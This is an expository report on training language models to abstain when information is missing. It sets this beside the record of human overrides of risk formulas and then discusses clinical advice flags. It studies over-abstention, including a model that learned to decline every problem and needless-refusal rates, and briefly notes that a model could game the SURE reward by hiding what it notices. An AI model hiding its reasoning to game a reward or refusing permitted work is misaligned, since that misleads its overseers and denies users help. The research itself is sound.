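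### Rewarding models for stopping early

Tsvilodub and colleagues studied the reasoning that models waste on unanswerable questions. In a small study, 83 people spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones. Reasoning models tended to write more when the question was unanswerable, although they needed at most about a quarter of that reasoning to identify what was missing.

Their reward, called SURE, penalises whatever the model writes after that point:

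reward = 0.5 + 0.5 × (1 if the response is right, otherwise 0) − 0.5 × (*n* − *k*) / *n*,

where *n* is the number of sentences in the working and *k* is the position of the first sentence that mentions missing information. (This *k* has nothing to do with the penalty above.) Suppose a model notices the gap in sentence 10, writes 40 sentences and then abstains correctly. It earns 1 − 0.5 × 30/40 = 0.625. If it stops after 12 sentences, it earns 0.92.

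If the written reasoning never mentions missing information, the penalty is zero. A model that overlooks the gap and answers earns 0.5, while one that notices it in sentence 10 of 40 and answers anyway earns 0.125. The penalty discourages the failure that Gu and colleagues described, but a model could also avoid it by no longer writing down what is missing. Abstention increased in the experiments, so this was evidently not the main effect. It would still be worth checking for in a system whose staff rely on the written reasoning.

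The researchers trained three models with about 4 billion parameters and one with 8 billion. Abstention recall rose by an average of 17.5 percentage points in the main results, though the figure in the abstract is 14.7%. Accuracy on answerable questions fell by three points, and the models' reasoning became 44% shorter.

A simpler reward, based only on whether the response was right, improved abstention more than SURE did. On most kinds of AbstentionBench question, the 4-billion-parameter models reached a recall of 85% with the simpler reward and 77% with SURE, compared with 69% before training. But SURE led to shorter reasoning and slightly better accuracy on the answerable questions (72% against 69%). The simpler reward might be the better choice for an advisory system that handles few cases and can reason at length about each.

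### Rewarding a safe fallback

Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, train a model to abstain without labeling any questions as unanswerable. All the training problems have answers, and the model learns from its own results which ones it is likely to get wrong. A success earns 1, an error earns 0, and a safe fallback such as "I don't know" earns a reward *f* in between.

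Rewarding a program for abstaining often failed under ordinary reinforcement learning. In a maze where the program could reach a difficult goal or retreat to a safe square, it stopped using the safe square when the fallback reward was 0.1. When the reward was 0.3 or more, it soon always retreated. A small language model trained on maths with a fallback reward of 0.4 ended up abstaining on every problem.

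Arora and colleagues trace this to the size of the training signal. Suppose a model abstains 999 times in 1,000 and succeeds once. The push towards success is proportional to how often the model already succeeds, so it has almost disappeared. Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximises

(1 − *f*) × log(chance of success) + *f* × log(1 − chance of error).

The logarithm gives rare successes much more weight. In this example, with *f* at 0.4, it makes the push towards success about 1,000 times stronger, if the model makes enough attempts to succeed at least once.

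The new objective also changes the ideal behaviour on hard problems. Suppose a model solves a problem with probability *s* whenever it tries. Under the ordinary reward, it should always try if *s* is above *f* and never if *s* is below. Under GracefulRL, it should still always try above *f*, but below *f* the objective is highest when it tries (1 − *f*) / (1 − *s*) of the time. With *f* at 0.8 and *s* at 0.1, that is 22%. Occasional attempts help a model that is still learning, but a hospital wouldn't want its adviser to guess on a fifth of the cases it can't handle. A real model may do better, since it can abandon an attempt that is going wrong.

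On problems from AIME, an American school mathematics competition, the most cautious setting cut errors from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered the success rate by only 3.1 points. The uncautious setting succeeded at most 20.9% of the time, so the cautious one must have abstained on at least 73% of the problems. In Minesweeper, a fallback reward of 0.5 reduced errors from 17.0% to 6.0% and raised successes from 67.4% to 77.4%, perhaps because careful play kept the board in a safer state.

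The model's written reasons for abstaining were that a calculation had become too long, that it couldn't recall a theorem, or that an intermediate result made no sense. These reasons are useful to a user, but they concern the model's own ability, and a model can reason through a case easily and still lack the fact that decides it.

### Needless abstention

A model that declines every question never gives unsupported advice, so abstention rates mean little without the rate of needless abstention. Tsvilodub and colleagues compared their method, on a single model, with one that monitors the model's internal activity and cuts its reasoning short when the question looks unanswerable.

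| Method | Abstained when it should | Abstained needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| Judge-Then-Solve, DeepSeek | 88.5% | 7.6% |
| Judge-Then-Solve, Qwen3 (30 billion parameters) | 72.4% | 5.3% |
| SURE, Qwen3 (4 billion) | 83.4% | 18.4% |
| Monitoring internal activity, Qwen3 (4 billion) | 79.2% | 33.3% |

Judge-Then-Solve was tested on different questions and with larger models, so its figures don't show that it is the better method. A rough measure for GracefulRL is the drop in success rate. On AIME, the 3.1-point drop amounts to at least one in seven of the problems the model would otherwise have solved.

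Even the lower rates would be a burden at work, where incomplete questions may be much less common than in these tests. About 60% of the questions used to train SURE were unanswerable. If only 30 of 1,000 case notes lacked a decisive fact, the DeepSeek model would, at its test rates, abstain on about 27 of those 30 and on 74 of the 970 complete ones, so roughly a quarter of its abstentions would be justified. At SURE's rates, only about one in eight would be.

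Training can also make a model much too cautious. After learning the Judge-Then-Solve format from worked examples alone, Qwen3 answered only 76.8% of complete questions. Reinforcement learning that penalized needless abstention then brought this back to about 95%.

A model can get a high F1 score even if it declines too many questions. F1 combines precision *P* and recall *R* as 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*). Arora and colleagues report that on AbstentionBench, their maths-trained model's average F1 rose from 0.472 at a low caution setting to 0.677 at the highest, compared with 0.590 for an ordinary model of the same size. But 44.7% of their test questions were unanswerable, so a program that declined every question would have a recall of 1, a precision of 0.447 and an F1 of 0.62. The model's highest score is not much better than that, although the comparison is rough because the researchers averaged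 F1 over 20 datasets with different mixes of questions.

### What developers report about their own models

The research models are much smaller than the ones people use most, so developers' reports on their own models are also useful. In its system card for Claude Sonnet 5, a report on how it tested the model, Anthropic states that the model does markedly better than Sonnet 4.6 on hallucination, the invention of false content.

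Anthropic's tests of an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, are more relevant to missing facts. *Honesty & Hallucinations*, a summary of that model's card, describes 500 prompts that referred to missing attachments or contained unfilled placeholders, and another 500 that required tools the model didn't have. The summary gives 84.8% as one of the rates at which the model responded without making something up.

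OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, describes behaviour close to the value-of-asking rule in the previous section. The model is supposed to fill routine gaps from context, ask focused questions when the answer could change the outcome, and wait for the user before consequential decisions. That is the right aim for an advisory system, though a launch announcement is weaker evidence than a published test. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) cautions that a lack of observed failures in its alignment tests does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and the same applies to tests of abstention.

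A missing attachment is also easy to spot, because the prompt mentions it. A model could do very well on such tests and still send the 34-year-old home without asking about her medicines.

### Why the training may not carry over to moral omissions

Most of the questions in these experiments obviously lack a fact needed to answer them. The pizza problem, for example, can't be solved without the number of slices. A model can learn to look for such gaps without learning which facts matter when someone needs advice.

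A case description may seem complete even when it omits a morally relevant fact. Suppose a nurse's note on the 34-year-old covers her symptoms and test results but doesn't mention her child. A model that follows the first two steps of Judge-Then-Solve could list the clinical findings, confirm that the Glasgow-Blatchford score needs nothing else, and write "ANSWERABLE".

Gu and colleagues call a question answerable if the information provided determines a single valid answer. A word problem can meet that standard, but a decision to discharge a patient never does, because some further fact could always reverse it. A model that applied the definition strictly would abstain on every patient. A useful model needs to judge whether a missing fact is likely enough and important enough to ask about. None of the four reward terms in Judge-Then-Solve teaches that directly, since each training question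 is either complete or incomplete.

Another problem is that a model can score well on AbstentionBench's moral dilemmas by replying that reasonable people disagree, without noticing that any fact is missing. The benchmark takes these dilemmas from a dataset called MoralChoice and files them under "subjective". The model should answer when the right choice is generally accepted and abstain when it is ambiguous. The judging program counts a response as abstaining if it presents several perspectives or states that there is no single objective answer.

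"It depends on your values" is an appropriate reply for some decisions. If the hospital has one free bed and two patients who could use it, people who know all the facts may still disagree about who should get it. But whether anyone can look after the child tonight is a factual question that the doctor could answer in a minute. That reply to the nurse's note would be useless, and a doctor who received it regularly would soon stop reading the replies.

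Better scores on subjective questions are weak evidence that a model notices moral omissions. Tsvilodub and colleagues report results for subjective and false-premise questions together. Recall on these rose from 46% to 61% with SURE and to 73% with the simpler reward. The models learned to decline more of these questions, but the score doesn't depend on whether they identified a missing fact. The same is true of GracefulRL's results on AbstentionBench, where the scoring program checks only for the words "I don't know".

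Judge-Then-Solve's training questions were mainly mathematical, but abstention also improved on a test that included history and medicine, so the habit seems to carry over to other subjects when it is clear that information is missing. Designers could add a question to the initial check, such as "Who else does this advice affect?" This might lead the model to ask whether the patient lives with anyone who depends on her.

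The model would probably also need suitable training examples. Designers could start from override notes such as "only carer of a toddler", remove the decisive fact from each case, and rewrite the text so that it reads as complete. Training would reward the model for asking about the right kind of fact, not merely for declining to answer. Each case would also need a second version missing only a trivial detail, such as where the patient parked, which the model should simply answer. Somebody would still have to decide which facts are decisive and which are trivial.

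## What overrides of actuarial and clinical tools show about exceptions

Psychologists have argued since the 1950s about which facts are decisive enough to justify overriding an actuarial tool, which predicts from how often things happened to similar people in the past. Paul Meehl gave the best-known example in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. As *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) retells it, a table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. The table has no column for broken legs, so its prediction is still 90%. Anyone who knows about the leg would put the chance near zero.

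### The four marks of a broken leg

Meehl returned to the example in a 1957 article, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* He asked whether the formula tells us to use our heads, or our heads tell us. A formula that could recognise the professor's case would need a variable for broken legs, and then the case would no longer be an exception. If people's heads tell them, somebody has to check how good their heads are at it. Meehl's answer was that people should overrule a formula when the situation is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise very seldom. Four things make the broken leg clear:

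1. It is an objective fact, which an X-ray can confirm.
2. Its link to the outcome is nearly perfect, since hardly anyone with a newly broken leg goes out to the cinema.
3. It doesn't interact with other facts. It keeps shy and outgoing professors at home alike.
4. The prediction needs no doubtful theory. By contrast, a therapist who expects the professor to stay at home because the film will stir up a buried childhood memory is relying on a theory that may be wrong.

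Meehl also worked out how strong an exception has to be. Suppose a formula gives a client a 0.75 chance of success. Predicting success for all such clients is right three times in four. Predicting failure for those with some special feature is better only if fewer than half of them succeed. A feature that lowers the chance to 0.6 is informative, but predicting success is still right more often. To justify predicting failure, the feature must be more than three times as common among clients who fail as among those who succeed, which is a likelihood ratio above 3. For the professor's 90%, the ratio must be above 9.

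The 0.5 cutoff is appropriate only if both mistakes are equally bad. At that cutoff, a fact could reverse the 34-year-old patient's 2.54% prediction only if it were more than 38 times as common among patients who need treatment as among those who don't. At the hospital's 5% threshold, the ratio needs to be only about 2, as calculated earlier. A hospital that considers wrong discharges much worse than unnecessary admissions can therefore accept weaker exceptions than Meehl's, if they favour admission.

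### The record of overrides

Formulas have usually predicted at least as well as experts. Recht describes a 1928 study by the sociologist Ernest Burgess, who scored men seeking parole in Illinois by counting how many of 21 favourable factors each had. Two prison psychiatrists judged the same men and could answer "uncertain". The first was correct for 85% of the men he expected to keep to their parole and 30% of those he expected to violate it. The second was correct for 80% and 51%. Burgess's count was correct for 86% and 51%, and it gave a prediction for every man. Grove and colleagues' review of 136 such comparisons, published in 2000, found that mechanical methods were clearly better in 46% and experts in fewer than 6%, with the rest close.

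Those studies compare an expert with a formula, whereas an expert who can override the formula sees its prediction and has to change it only where it is wrong. Dawes, Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence on overrides in *Clinical versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that clinicians left to themselves find too many exceptions, so their wrong changes outnumber their right ones. They thought clinicians might beat the formula if they overruled it less often, but nobody had tested this properly.

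Much of the later evidence comes from probation and parole services, where officers use a points score to decide how closely to supervise someone. *An Examination of the Professional Override of the Level of Service Inventory* (Orton, Hogan and Wormith, 2021) draws on the records of 40,539 people in Ontario. Officers overrode the score in 15.4% of cases, and 94.1% of the overrides raised the risk level. The adjusted levels generally predicted reoffending less well than the original ones.

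Cohen, Lowenkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Risk Assessment Overrides*, studied 259,571 people under federal supervision in the United States. The risk assessment tool scores 15 factors and sorts people into four risk levels. Officers overrode the tool for 10.6% of people, nearly always to assign a higher level. About half of these overrides followed a policy for certain groups, mostly people convicted of sex offences. The other half were discretionary and required a written justification from the officer and approval from a supervisor.

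Across all the overrides, the AUROC for predicting rearrest fell from 0.67 to 0.56. That fall exaggerates the failure of officers' judgment. Overrides under the sex-offence policy put 93% of the people concerned in the top level, and a classification that treats nearly everyone alike can hardly rank them. The discretionary overrides are a fairer test, and for them the AUROC fell from 0.67 to 0.63:

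| Risk level | Rearrested within two years, grouped by score | Rearrested within two years, grouped by level after override | People at this level by score | People at this level after override |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 7.4% | 9.7% | 6,851 | 175 |
| Low/moderate | 20.6% | 7.6% | 4,426 | 5,169 |
| Moderate | 29.3% | 18.1% | 1,919 | 3,731 |
| High | 18.8% | 21.7% | 32 | 4,153 |

Nearly all of the 5,169 people whom officers placed at low/moderate had scored low, and they were still rearrested at the rate of a low-risk group. The 175 people whom officers moved down to low had a rearrest rate well below 20.6%, the rate at the level most of them came from. So the rare overrides towards leniency may have been well judged, though the number is small. But Cohen and colleagues report that in Guay and Parent's 2018 study of 3,646 people in Canada, most of the 237 overrides lowered the risk level,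 and prediction still got worse.

Closer supervision might have prevented some of the offences that officers feared, which would make good overrides look bad. Cohen and colleagues reply that the overall rearrest rate was 15.0% under both classifications, but it had to be, because both cover the same people. A smaller 2016 study of the same tool, by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, gives a better answer. It found that people with overrides reoffended at about the same rate as others with the same original risk level. If the officers had spotted extra risk, supervision would have had to cancel it almost exactly to produce that result.

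The officers' written reasons help explain the result. More than half concerned things the tool already measures, such as drug problems, criminal history and unemployment. Drug and alcohol problems alone appeared in a quarter of the discretionary overrides. Cohen and colleagues call overriding for such reasons double-counting. An officer who reads a long account of somebody's addiction may feel that a point or two is too little, but the formula already counts addiction, whereas it has no variable for a broken leg.

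Cohen and colleagues don't recommend banning overrides. Officers who couldn't override the tool might supervise people more closely than their level requires, or enter false answers to get the level they want. Developers of such tools have suggested limiting overrides to 10% of cases, or even 2% to 3%.

### Bail judges who did worse than chance

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), the best study of overrides, covers 37,855 bail cases before 62 judges in a large American city. An algorithm recommended releasing or detaining each defendant before trial, and judges overrode it in 18% of cases. They overrode 12% of its recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain. The outcome measured was misconduct, meaning a missed court date or a new arrest.

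A simple comparison would confuse leniency with skill, since a judge who releases more people takes more risks. Angelova and colleagues therefore compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 85% of defendants, the comparison was with the 85% whom the algorithm scored as safest. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. The researchers estimated this as follows:

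1. The court assigned cases to judges more or less at random within each shift, so the judges saw similar defendants.
2. Among defendants below a given risk score, some judges released nearly everybody and others released fewer.
3. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate against the release rate and extended the line to 100%. That gives the misconduct rate to expect if every defendant below that score went free.
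4. They repeated this for many risk scores, which gave the algorithm's expected results at each release rate.

Allowing for sampling error, an estimated 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm (standard error about 6 points). On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points. About 69% of the judges did worse than random release would have, though this estimate is less certain (standard error 14 points). Defendants whom the judges released had a misconduct rate of 15.9%, compared with an estimated 14.7% if everybody had been released.

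The remaining 10% of judges did better than the algorithm. A judge's results in the first half of the period helped predict those in the second half, so their success wasn't just luck. The better judges overrode the algorithm no less often than the others. They treated the facts it used in much the same way, and the difference seems to lie in how they used facts it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight than the others to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, and less to demographic facts such as race. The weaker judges were also less willing to release people who had no telephone number or lived out of state, although neither fact predicted misconduct well.

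Dramatic events also affected the weaker judges. In the four shifts after they heard the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, their release rate for other defendants fell by 5.6 percentage points. The better judges' rate barely changed. These comparisons are rough because the estimates for individual judges were noisy and the better group included anyone who was not very likely to be worse than the algorithm.

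The judges had little chance to discover a broken leg. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, which lasted less than five minutes and rarely included a question to the defendant. An emergency doctor who examines a patient and asks about her medicines has a much better chance of finding one.

### Screeners who resisted wrong scores

Child-welfare workers in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, did better. They answer calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide which ones to investigate. In 2016 the county gave them a tool that turns administrative records into a risk score from 1 to 20. Some of its database queries wrongly returned zeros, so it showed the wrong score for some families. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and checked whether the workers had followed the wrong ones. The data covered 11,802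 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher and about 30% of the others. The visits that followed supported these choices, as social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families with an underestimated score, compared with 15% of the other investigated families in that range. Workers were worse at spotting scores that were too high, except at the very top of the scale, where they often needed a supervisor's approval to drop a call. They investigated 66% of all calls marked as needing this approval, but 57% of those marked by mistake.

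A later regression analysis by Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova (2022), also called *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, reached a similar conclusion, though it found a slight tendency to defer to the tool where dropping a call required approval. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022) again found that workers were more likely to investigate when the displayed score was too low, and that senior staff investigated more calls than junior staff when the facts and scores were the same.

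The workers had heard the call and could look up the records that the tool had misread. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. So the fault mostly tested whether they could work around a corrupted input, not recognise a fact with no place in the schema. They may not have noticed that a score was wrong, since paying more attention to the call and the family's file than to the score would have produced the same pattern. This is a good reason for an advisory system to leave the original evidence in front of the person who decides.

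A randomised trial gives stronger evidence that workers and a tool can improve decisions together. In *Better Together?*, Grimon and Mills (2025) gave child-protection workers an algorithm's score for some of 4,681 cases. Access to the score reduced children's hospital admissions for injuries by 21%. The workers didn't follow it mechanically, and notes of their discussions suggest it turned their attention to other information that complemented it. The main comparison is between workers with and without the tool, so it doesn't show how the tool would have done alone.

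Workers' reasons for departing from a score don't always meet Meehl's standard. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) read transcripts of caseworkers' discussions and found that the caseworkers ignored middling scores and paid attention to extreme ones. When they disagreed with a score, they argued that the algorithm put too much weight on a family's history or on particular risk factors. Data from past cases can settle such disputes about the formula's weights much better than discussion among caseworkers can.

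### Recht's objection to the contest

Recht accepts the evidence for formulas but thinks the rules of the comparison almost guarantee their victory. Meehl's comparison requires a short list of possible outcomes and gives the expert and the formula the same coded data. It then judges them by their average score. Write *x* for the data on a case and *q*ₓ for the share of cases with that *x* in which the outcome occurs. The average score is

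Σ (*n*ₓ / *N*) × [*q*ₓ *S*(*p*ₓ, 1) + (1 − *q*ₓ) *S*(*p*ₓ, 0)],

where *n*ₓ is the number of cases with data *x*, *N* is the total, *p*ₓ is the prediction for those cases, and *S* is the penalty for that prediction when the outcome does (1) or doesn't (0) occur. The best *p*ₓ depends only on *q*ₓ, which is a rate. An expert who knows nothing beyond *x* can therefore at best match a good table of rates. Recht calls this metrical determinism: once people agree on how to score decisions, the scoring rule fixes which decisions are best.

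The argument explains why experts rarely beat the formula when they have the same data. It doesn't cover an expert who knows about the broken leg, because that expert has more than *x*. It also doesn't explain the bail results. Those judges had everything the algorithm had and more, so in principle they could have done at least as well. Most did worse than chance, so they must have misused some of what they knew.

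Meehl anticipated the reply that experts notice things a table leaves out. He agreed that they sometimes do, but asked how often they are right when they say that a case is different. Since people can count how often, he ended his 1954 book with the words "always the actuary will have the final word". Recht disagrees, because a doctor or a judge may consider benefits that no outcome measure records, and the person affected by a decision cares more about their own case than about the average. He also warns that heavy reliance on formulas can erode expertise and make people complacent, and that formulas become outdated as populations change.

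Meehl's argument is stronger when the dispute is about a prediction, because an average is made up of individual patients, and a doctor who sends the wrong ones home harms particular people. When the dispute is about what matters, Recht's is stronger, because counting correct predictions can't show whether the hospital is predicting the right thing.

### How an expert can know more and still do harm

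An expert's exceptions can contain real information and still make decisions worse, so these results need not conflict with the bleeding study described earlier, in which doctors' decisions carried information that the score lacked. Suppose a formula gives each of 100 clients a 0.75 chance of success, and 75 of them succeed. A clinician overrules the formula for 20, predicting that they will fail. Four of these have something as decisive as a broken leg, and all four fail. The other 16 only seem doubtful to the clinician, and 12 of them succeed, so the clinician is wrong about 12 of the 20.

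| Policy | Right predictions out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Follow the formula for everyone | 75 |
| Overrule it for all 20 | 71 |
| Overrule it only for the four with a decisive fact | 79 |

The clinician's choices are informative, because only 60% of the 20 cases succeed, compared with 79% of the other 80. A test like the one in the bleeding study could detect this difference given enough cases. But 60% is above Meehl's cutoff of 50%, so overruling the formula for all 20 loses four right answers, while overruling it only on the decisive facts gains four. Dawes, Faust and Meehl's conjecture about clinicians who override sparingly amounts to moving from the second row of the table to the third.

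An expert's doubts about the other 16 clients could still be useful if they led somebody to ask a question, but they shouldn't reverse the prediction by themselves. Some doubts contain no information, as with the judges who became stricter after hearing about somebody else's crime.

Caution also explains part of the record on overrides, as it did with the emergency doctors in the bleeding study. A probation officer may raise a risk level because a missed offence would be much worse than some unnecessary supervision. That preference for one error over the other is better expressed by lowering the threshold for everybody, because overrides apply it only to the people who happen to alarm the officer.

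### Overrides made for moral reasons

Suppose a doctor accepts that the 34-year-old patient has a 2.54% risk but keeps her in hospital because nobody else can look after her child. She will probably need no treatment, and a study of accuracy would then count the override as a mistake, although the doctor never disagreed with the prediction. If the patient did bleed, the study would credit the doctor with predicting it, which the doctor hadn't done.

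In the federal study, 8.9% of the discretionary overrides with a recorded reason mentioned that the person was under location monitoring. Cohen and colleagues interpret such overrides as a sign that the case needed more work, not that the person was more dangerous. They question whether workload is a good reason for an override, but the accuracy figures can't be used to settle this because they count each of these overrides as a failed forecast. De-Arteaga and colleagues similarly note that risk is only one factor when hotline workers decide whether to investigate, so a worker can trust the score and still depart from it.

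The bail study avoids most of this difficulty because bail has a narrow legal purpose. A judge who released a mother for her children's sake would be breaking the legal rule, so Angelova and colleagues could reasonably count any resulting misconduct against the judge. To check whether forbidden aims might explain the results, they also repeated the analysis for groups defined by race, age, education and seriousness of the charge. In every group, at least 74% of the judges did worse than the algorithm. They didn't report a comparison by family status, so some of the judges' apparent errors could have been acts of mercy.

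People could also use moral reasons as an excuse for overrides. An officer whose predictions keep failing might start to cite public safety instead. Software can make this harder by asking the user to choose between two statements: "I think the predicted risk is wrong" and "I accept the predicted risk, but the advice is wrong for another reason". The institution can check the first against outcomes and have colleagues review the second.

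### Which exceptions a system should flag

Like Meehl's clinician, an AI system that flags a possible exception has noticed something outside the formula and has to judge whether it matters. The override record suggests that it will tend to flag too much, particularly if it learned from the notes of people who did. Before applying Meehl's marks, it should therefore check that the fact isn't already in the formula, which alone would have stopped many of the federal overrides.

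The second mark needs a small change. Where errors have unequal costs, a fact doesn't have to make the outcome nearly certain. It has to carry the case past the decision threshold, and do so for almost everyone to whom it applies. Here is how some facts from a nurse's note might fare with the bleeding score:

| Fact | Assessment | What the system should do |
|---|---|---|
| The haemoglobin result came from another patient | Easy to check, and it makes the total meaningless whatever else is true | Withhold the advice until staff repeat the test |
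| She has vomited a large amount of fresh blood since the tests | Objective, and urgent for any patient | Withhold the advice and call a doctor |
| She takes apixaban | Objective, but the added risk is uncertain and varies with her dose and kidney function | Name the drug and suggest that a doctor reviews the case |
| Her pulse is 104 | Already in the score | Nothing |
| She "seems the type to exaggerate" | Neither objective nor based on a sound theory | Nothing |

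Apixaban reverses the advice under one of the two risk estimates used earlier but not under the other, so a system that treated it as a broken leg would overstate what is known. It is still common and important enough to mention. The lasting remedy is to add it to the score as a variable, so that data can determine its weight.

The fact that she has a child at home would fail Meehl's second mark, because it may not change her chance of bleeding at all. The third mark is also unsuitable, because this fact inherently interacts with others. Whether the child is a reason to keep her in or to send her home depends on who else is in the house. A system that applied the four marks to every candidate would discard nearly all moral omissions.

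To test whether a moral fact justifies an exception, the system can assume the predicted risk is correct and check whether the fact would still change what the doctor ought to do. Staff should still be able to verify the fact, as Meehl's first mark requires. To guard against favouritism, the hospital should also be willing to accept the same reason from every patient in the same position. The fact should not be one that the law or the designers have deliberately excluded, as the law excludes family status from bail decisions.

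Being a sole carer passes as a reason for an exception. Staff can ask who is at home, the danger to a three-year-old left alone with an unconscious parent doesn't depend on the accuracy of the score, and a hospital could apply the same reason to anyone caring alone for a small child. A patient's standing in the community would fail, because few hospitals would want to defend keeping a councillor in while sending home a cleaner with the same risk. How the child affects the advice depends on other facts, so the flag should lead to a question about who can look after her tonight, and the doctor can decide once the patient has answered.

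## Writing the flag and handing the case to a person

A doctor is more likely to ask the 34-year-old whether anyone can look after her child if a message on the screen prompts the question. A busy doctor may spend only a few seconds on that message, so it has to be short and specific.

### What a flag should contain

A useful flag has five parts. For this patient, a system that can read the nurse's note could fill them in as follows:

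| Part | Apixaban | Child |
|---|---|---|
| The fact | She takes apixaban | She is the only carer of a three-year-old |
| Why the score leaves it out | It has no field for blood thinners | It predicts the need for treatment, not what happens at home |
| Which way it pushes the advice | Towards admission, by an uncertain amount | Depends on who can help tonight |
| The advice without it | Discharge with follow-up | Discharge with follow-up |
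| Who decides | A senior doctor | The doctor and the patient together |

On the screen, this could read: "The score of 1 suggests discharge. It doesn't account for apixaban, which the patient takes and which may raise her risk. A senior doctor should review this. The score also leaves out her three-year-old, who has no other carer. Ask the patient who could help tonight, then decide with her."

If the doctor learns that the patient stopped taking apixaban last month and that her sister is staying with her, the doctor can return to the advice already included in the flag. The flag also directs each fact to someone with the authority to weigh it.

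A bad flag might read: "Caution: this patient may have risk factors outside the model. Confidence is low. Please use clinical judgement." The doctor can't check a risk factor that the message doesn't name. The statement about confidence is also false, because in the invented example the tool's confidence that she won't need treatment is 97.5%. "High bleeding risk: do not discharge" would also be a bad flag, because it turns an uncertain added risk into an order and doesn't mention the child.

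A tool that receives only the nine fields can't write the good flag. It can still print a list of its known omissions, or build them into its advice.

### Silence, disclaimers, conditions and referrals

In the earlier example, 30 of the 1,000 patients with identical records take a blood thinner. Suppose a question about medicines takes one minute and a senior doctor's review takes 20.

| Response | What the doctor sees | Staff time | Effect for the 30 |
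|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | "Discharge." | None | Doctors find only those they happen to ask |
| General disclaimer | "Discharge. This tool may not consider all relevant factors." | Almost none | Probably the same as silence |
| Conditional advice | "Discharge, unless she takes a blood thinner. If so, call a senior doctor." | 27 hours | Doctors find nearly all, if they ask |
| Referral | "No advice. Call a senior doctor." | 333 hours | Depends on what the senior doctor asks |

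At the earlier rate of ten staff hours per unnecessary admission, finding all 30 is worth about 900 hours. Both conditional advice and referral could therefore be worth the staff time they take, but conditional advice takes far less. It also works for the child, where the advice could be "Discharge if another adult can be with them tonight."

Conditional advice covers only the facts that somebody thought to list. Referral is better when a note contains something important that the system can't interpret, since a person can follow it up. Silence is right when a fact could not change the decision. The disclaimer is of little use, because it is the same for every patient and so can't help a doctor tell them apart.

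### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

A language model that gives advice has to choose among the same responses. Under the 2025 editions of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, a model should give its best answer and state its assumptions if a request is fairly clear. If the consequences of a wrong assumption would be too serious, it should usually ask a question and explain what is unclear. The Model Spec also ranks the possible results from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer.

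The constitution Anthropic published for its Claude models in January 2026 relies more on general judgement. Claude is meant to ask for clarification when a request is genuinely ambiguous, admit when it doesn't know something, and volunteer information the user would probably want. Needless caveats and too many questions during simple tasks count as faults.

Suppose a doctor asks either company's model whether a patient with a score of 1 can go home. The request isn't ambiguous, so a rule about ambiguity alone wouldn't lead the model to mention the child. OpenAI's test of how serious a wrong assumption would be might lead it to, as might Anthropic's request to volunteer useful information, but both depend on the model recognising that the child matters.

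### Telling people which facts a model lacks

In *Toward Supporting Perceptual Complementarity in Human-AI Collaboration via Reflection on Unobservables* (2023), Holstein, De-Arteaga and colleagues tested flags about missing facts with 664 people in the United States, who estimated house prices with a model's help. Participants saw eight facts about each house. The model lacked three of them: the number of full bathrooms, the type of heating, and a rating of the materials and finish. Everyone priced 12 practice houses, learning the true price after each, and then 12 test houses without feedback.

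One group received no notice about the missing facts. A second group saw a notice naming them, but only once, before the practice houses. A third also saw the notice beside every house, with the three facts highlighted in yellow and a suggestion to take them into account.

The repeated notice changed how people reached their estimates. Participants with a lot of experience browsing homes had relied less on the model than others, and the notice led them to combine its estimate with the missing facts. But it didn't make people significantly more accurate. On average, participants beat the model by $17,466 without a notice, $15,560 with the single notice and $20,226 with the repeated one.

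Less experienced people who saw only the single notice made slightly larger errors than those who saw none, by about 0.035 standard deviations, which was at the edge of statistical significance. Holstein and colleagues suspect that the notice made these people distrust the model without helping them correct it. The notice named the missing facts only at the start, so some participants may have remembered only that the model was flawed. Naming the missing facts again beside each house seemed to prevent the harm.

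The experiment may have left little room for notices to help. People had only eight facts to look at and saw the true price after every practice house, so they could work out for themselves what the model was missing. Across the three groups, 80% said they had used at least one of the missing facts. A doctor, by contrast, has far more to read and may never learn what happened to a patient who went home.

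One participant described a good way to use such a notice. They "assumed the model is taking an average stance" on the missing facts, then adjusted the price up or down. The bleeding tool's 2.54% is the same kind of average, so a doctor should raise it after learning that a patient takes a blood thinner, or lower it slightly, to 2%, after learning that she doesn't.

A flag can also lead people to count a fact twice. Heating predicted house prices well by itself, but adding it to the model raised accuracy by only 0.8 percentage points, because the other facts already provided most of that information. Holstein and colleagues saw no double-counting in their experiment, though heating varied so little among the practice houses that people could easily learn to ignore it. In the hospital, a patient who takes a blood thinner because of heart failure already has two points for the heart failure,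 so a flag for that patient should mention those points.

### Asking for an adjustment

When people combine advice with their own view, they often waste what they know. In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, participants forecast demand for 20 products with an algorithm's help. They tended to average their own forecast with the algorithm's, using the same weights whether or not they knew something useful that the algorithm lacked. This raised their errors by 20% to 61%.

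Suppose a doctor always averages the tool's estimate with their own. For a patient with nothing unusual, the tool estimates a 2.54% risk and the doctor's instinct is 10%, so the doctor settles on 6.3% and admits her needlessly. For a patient on a blood thinner, the tool again estimates 2.54%, and the doctor correctly guesses 20% but settles on 11.3%. The doctor should have kept the tool's figure for the first patient and moved much further from it for the second.

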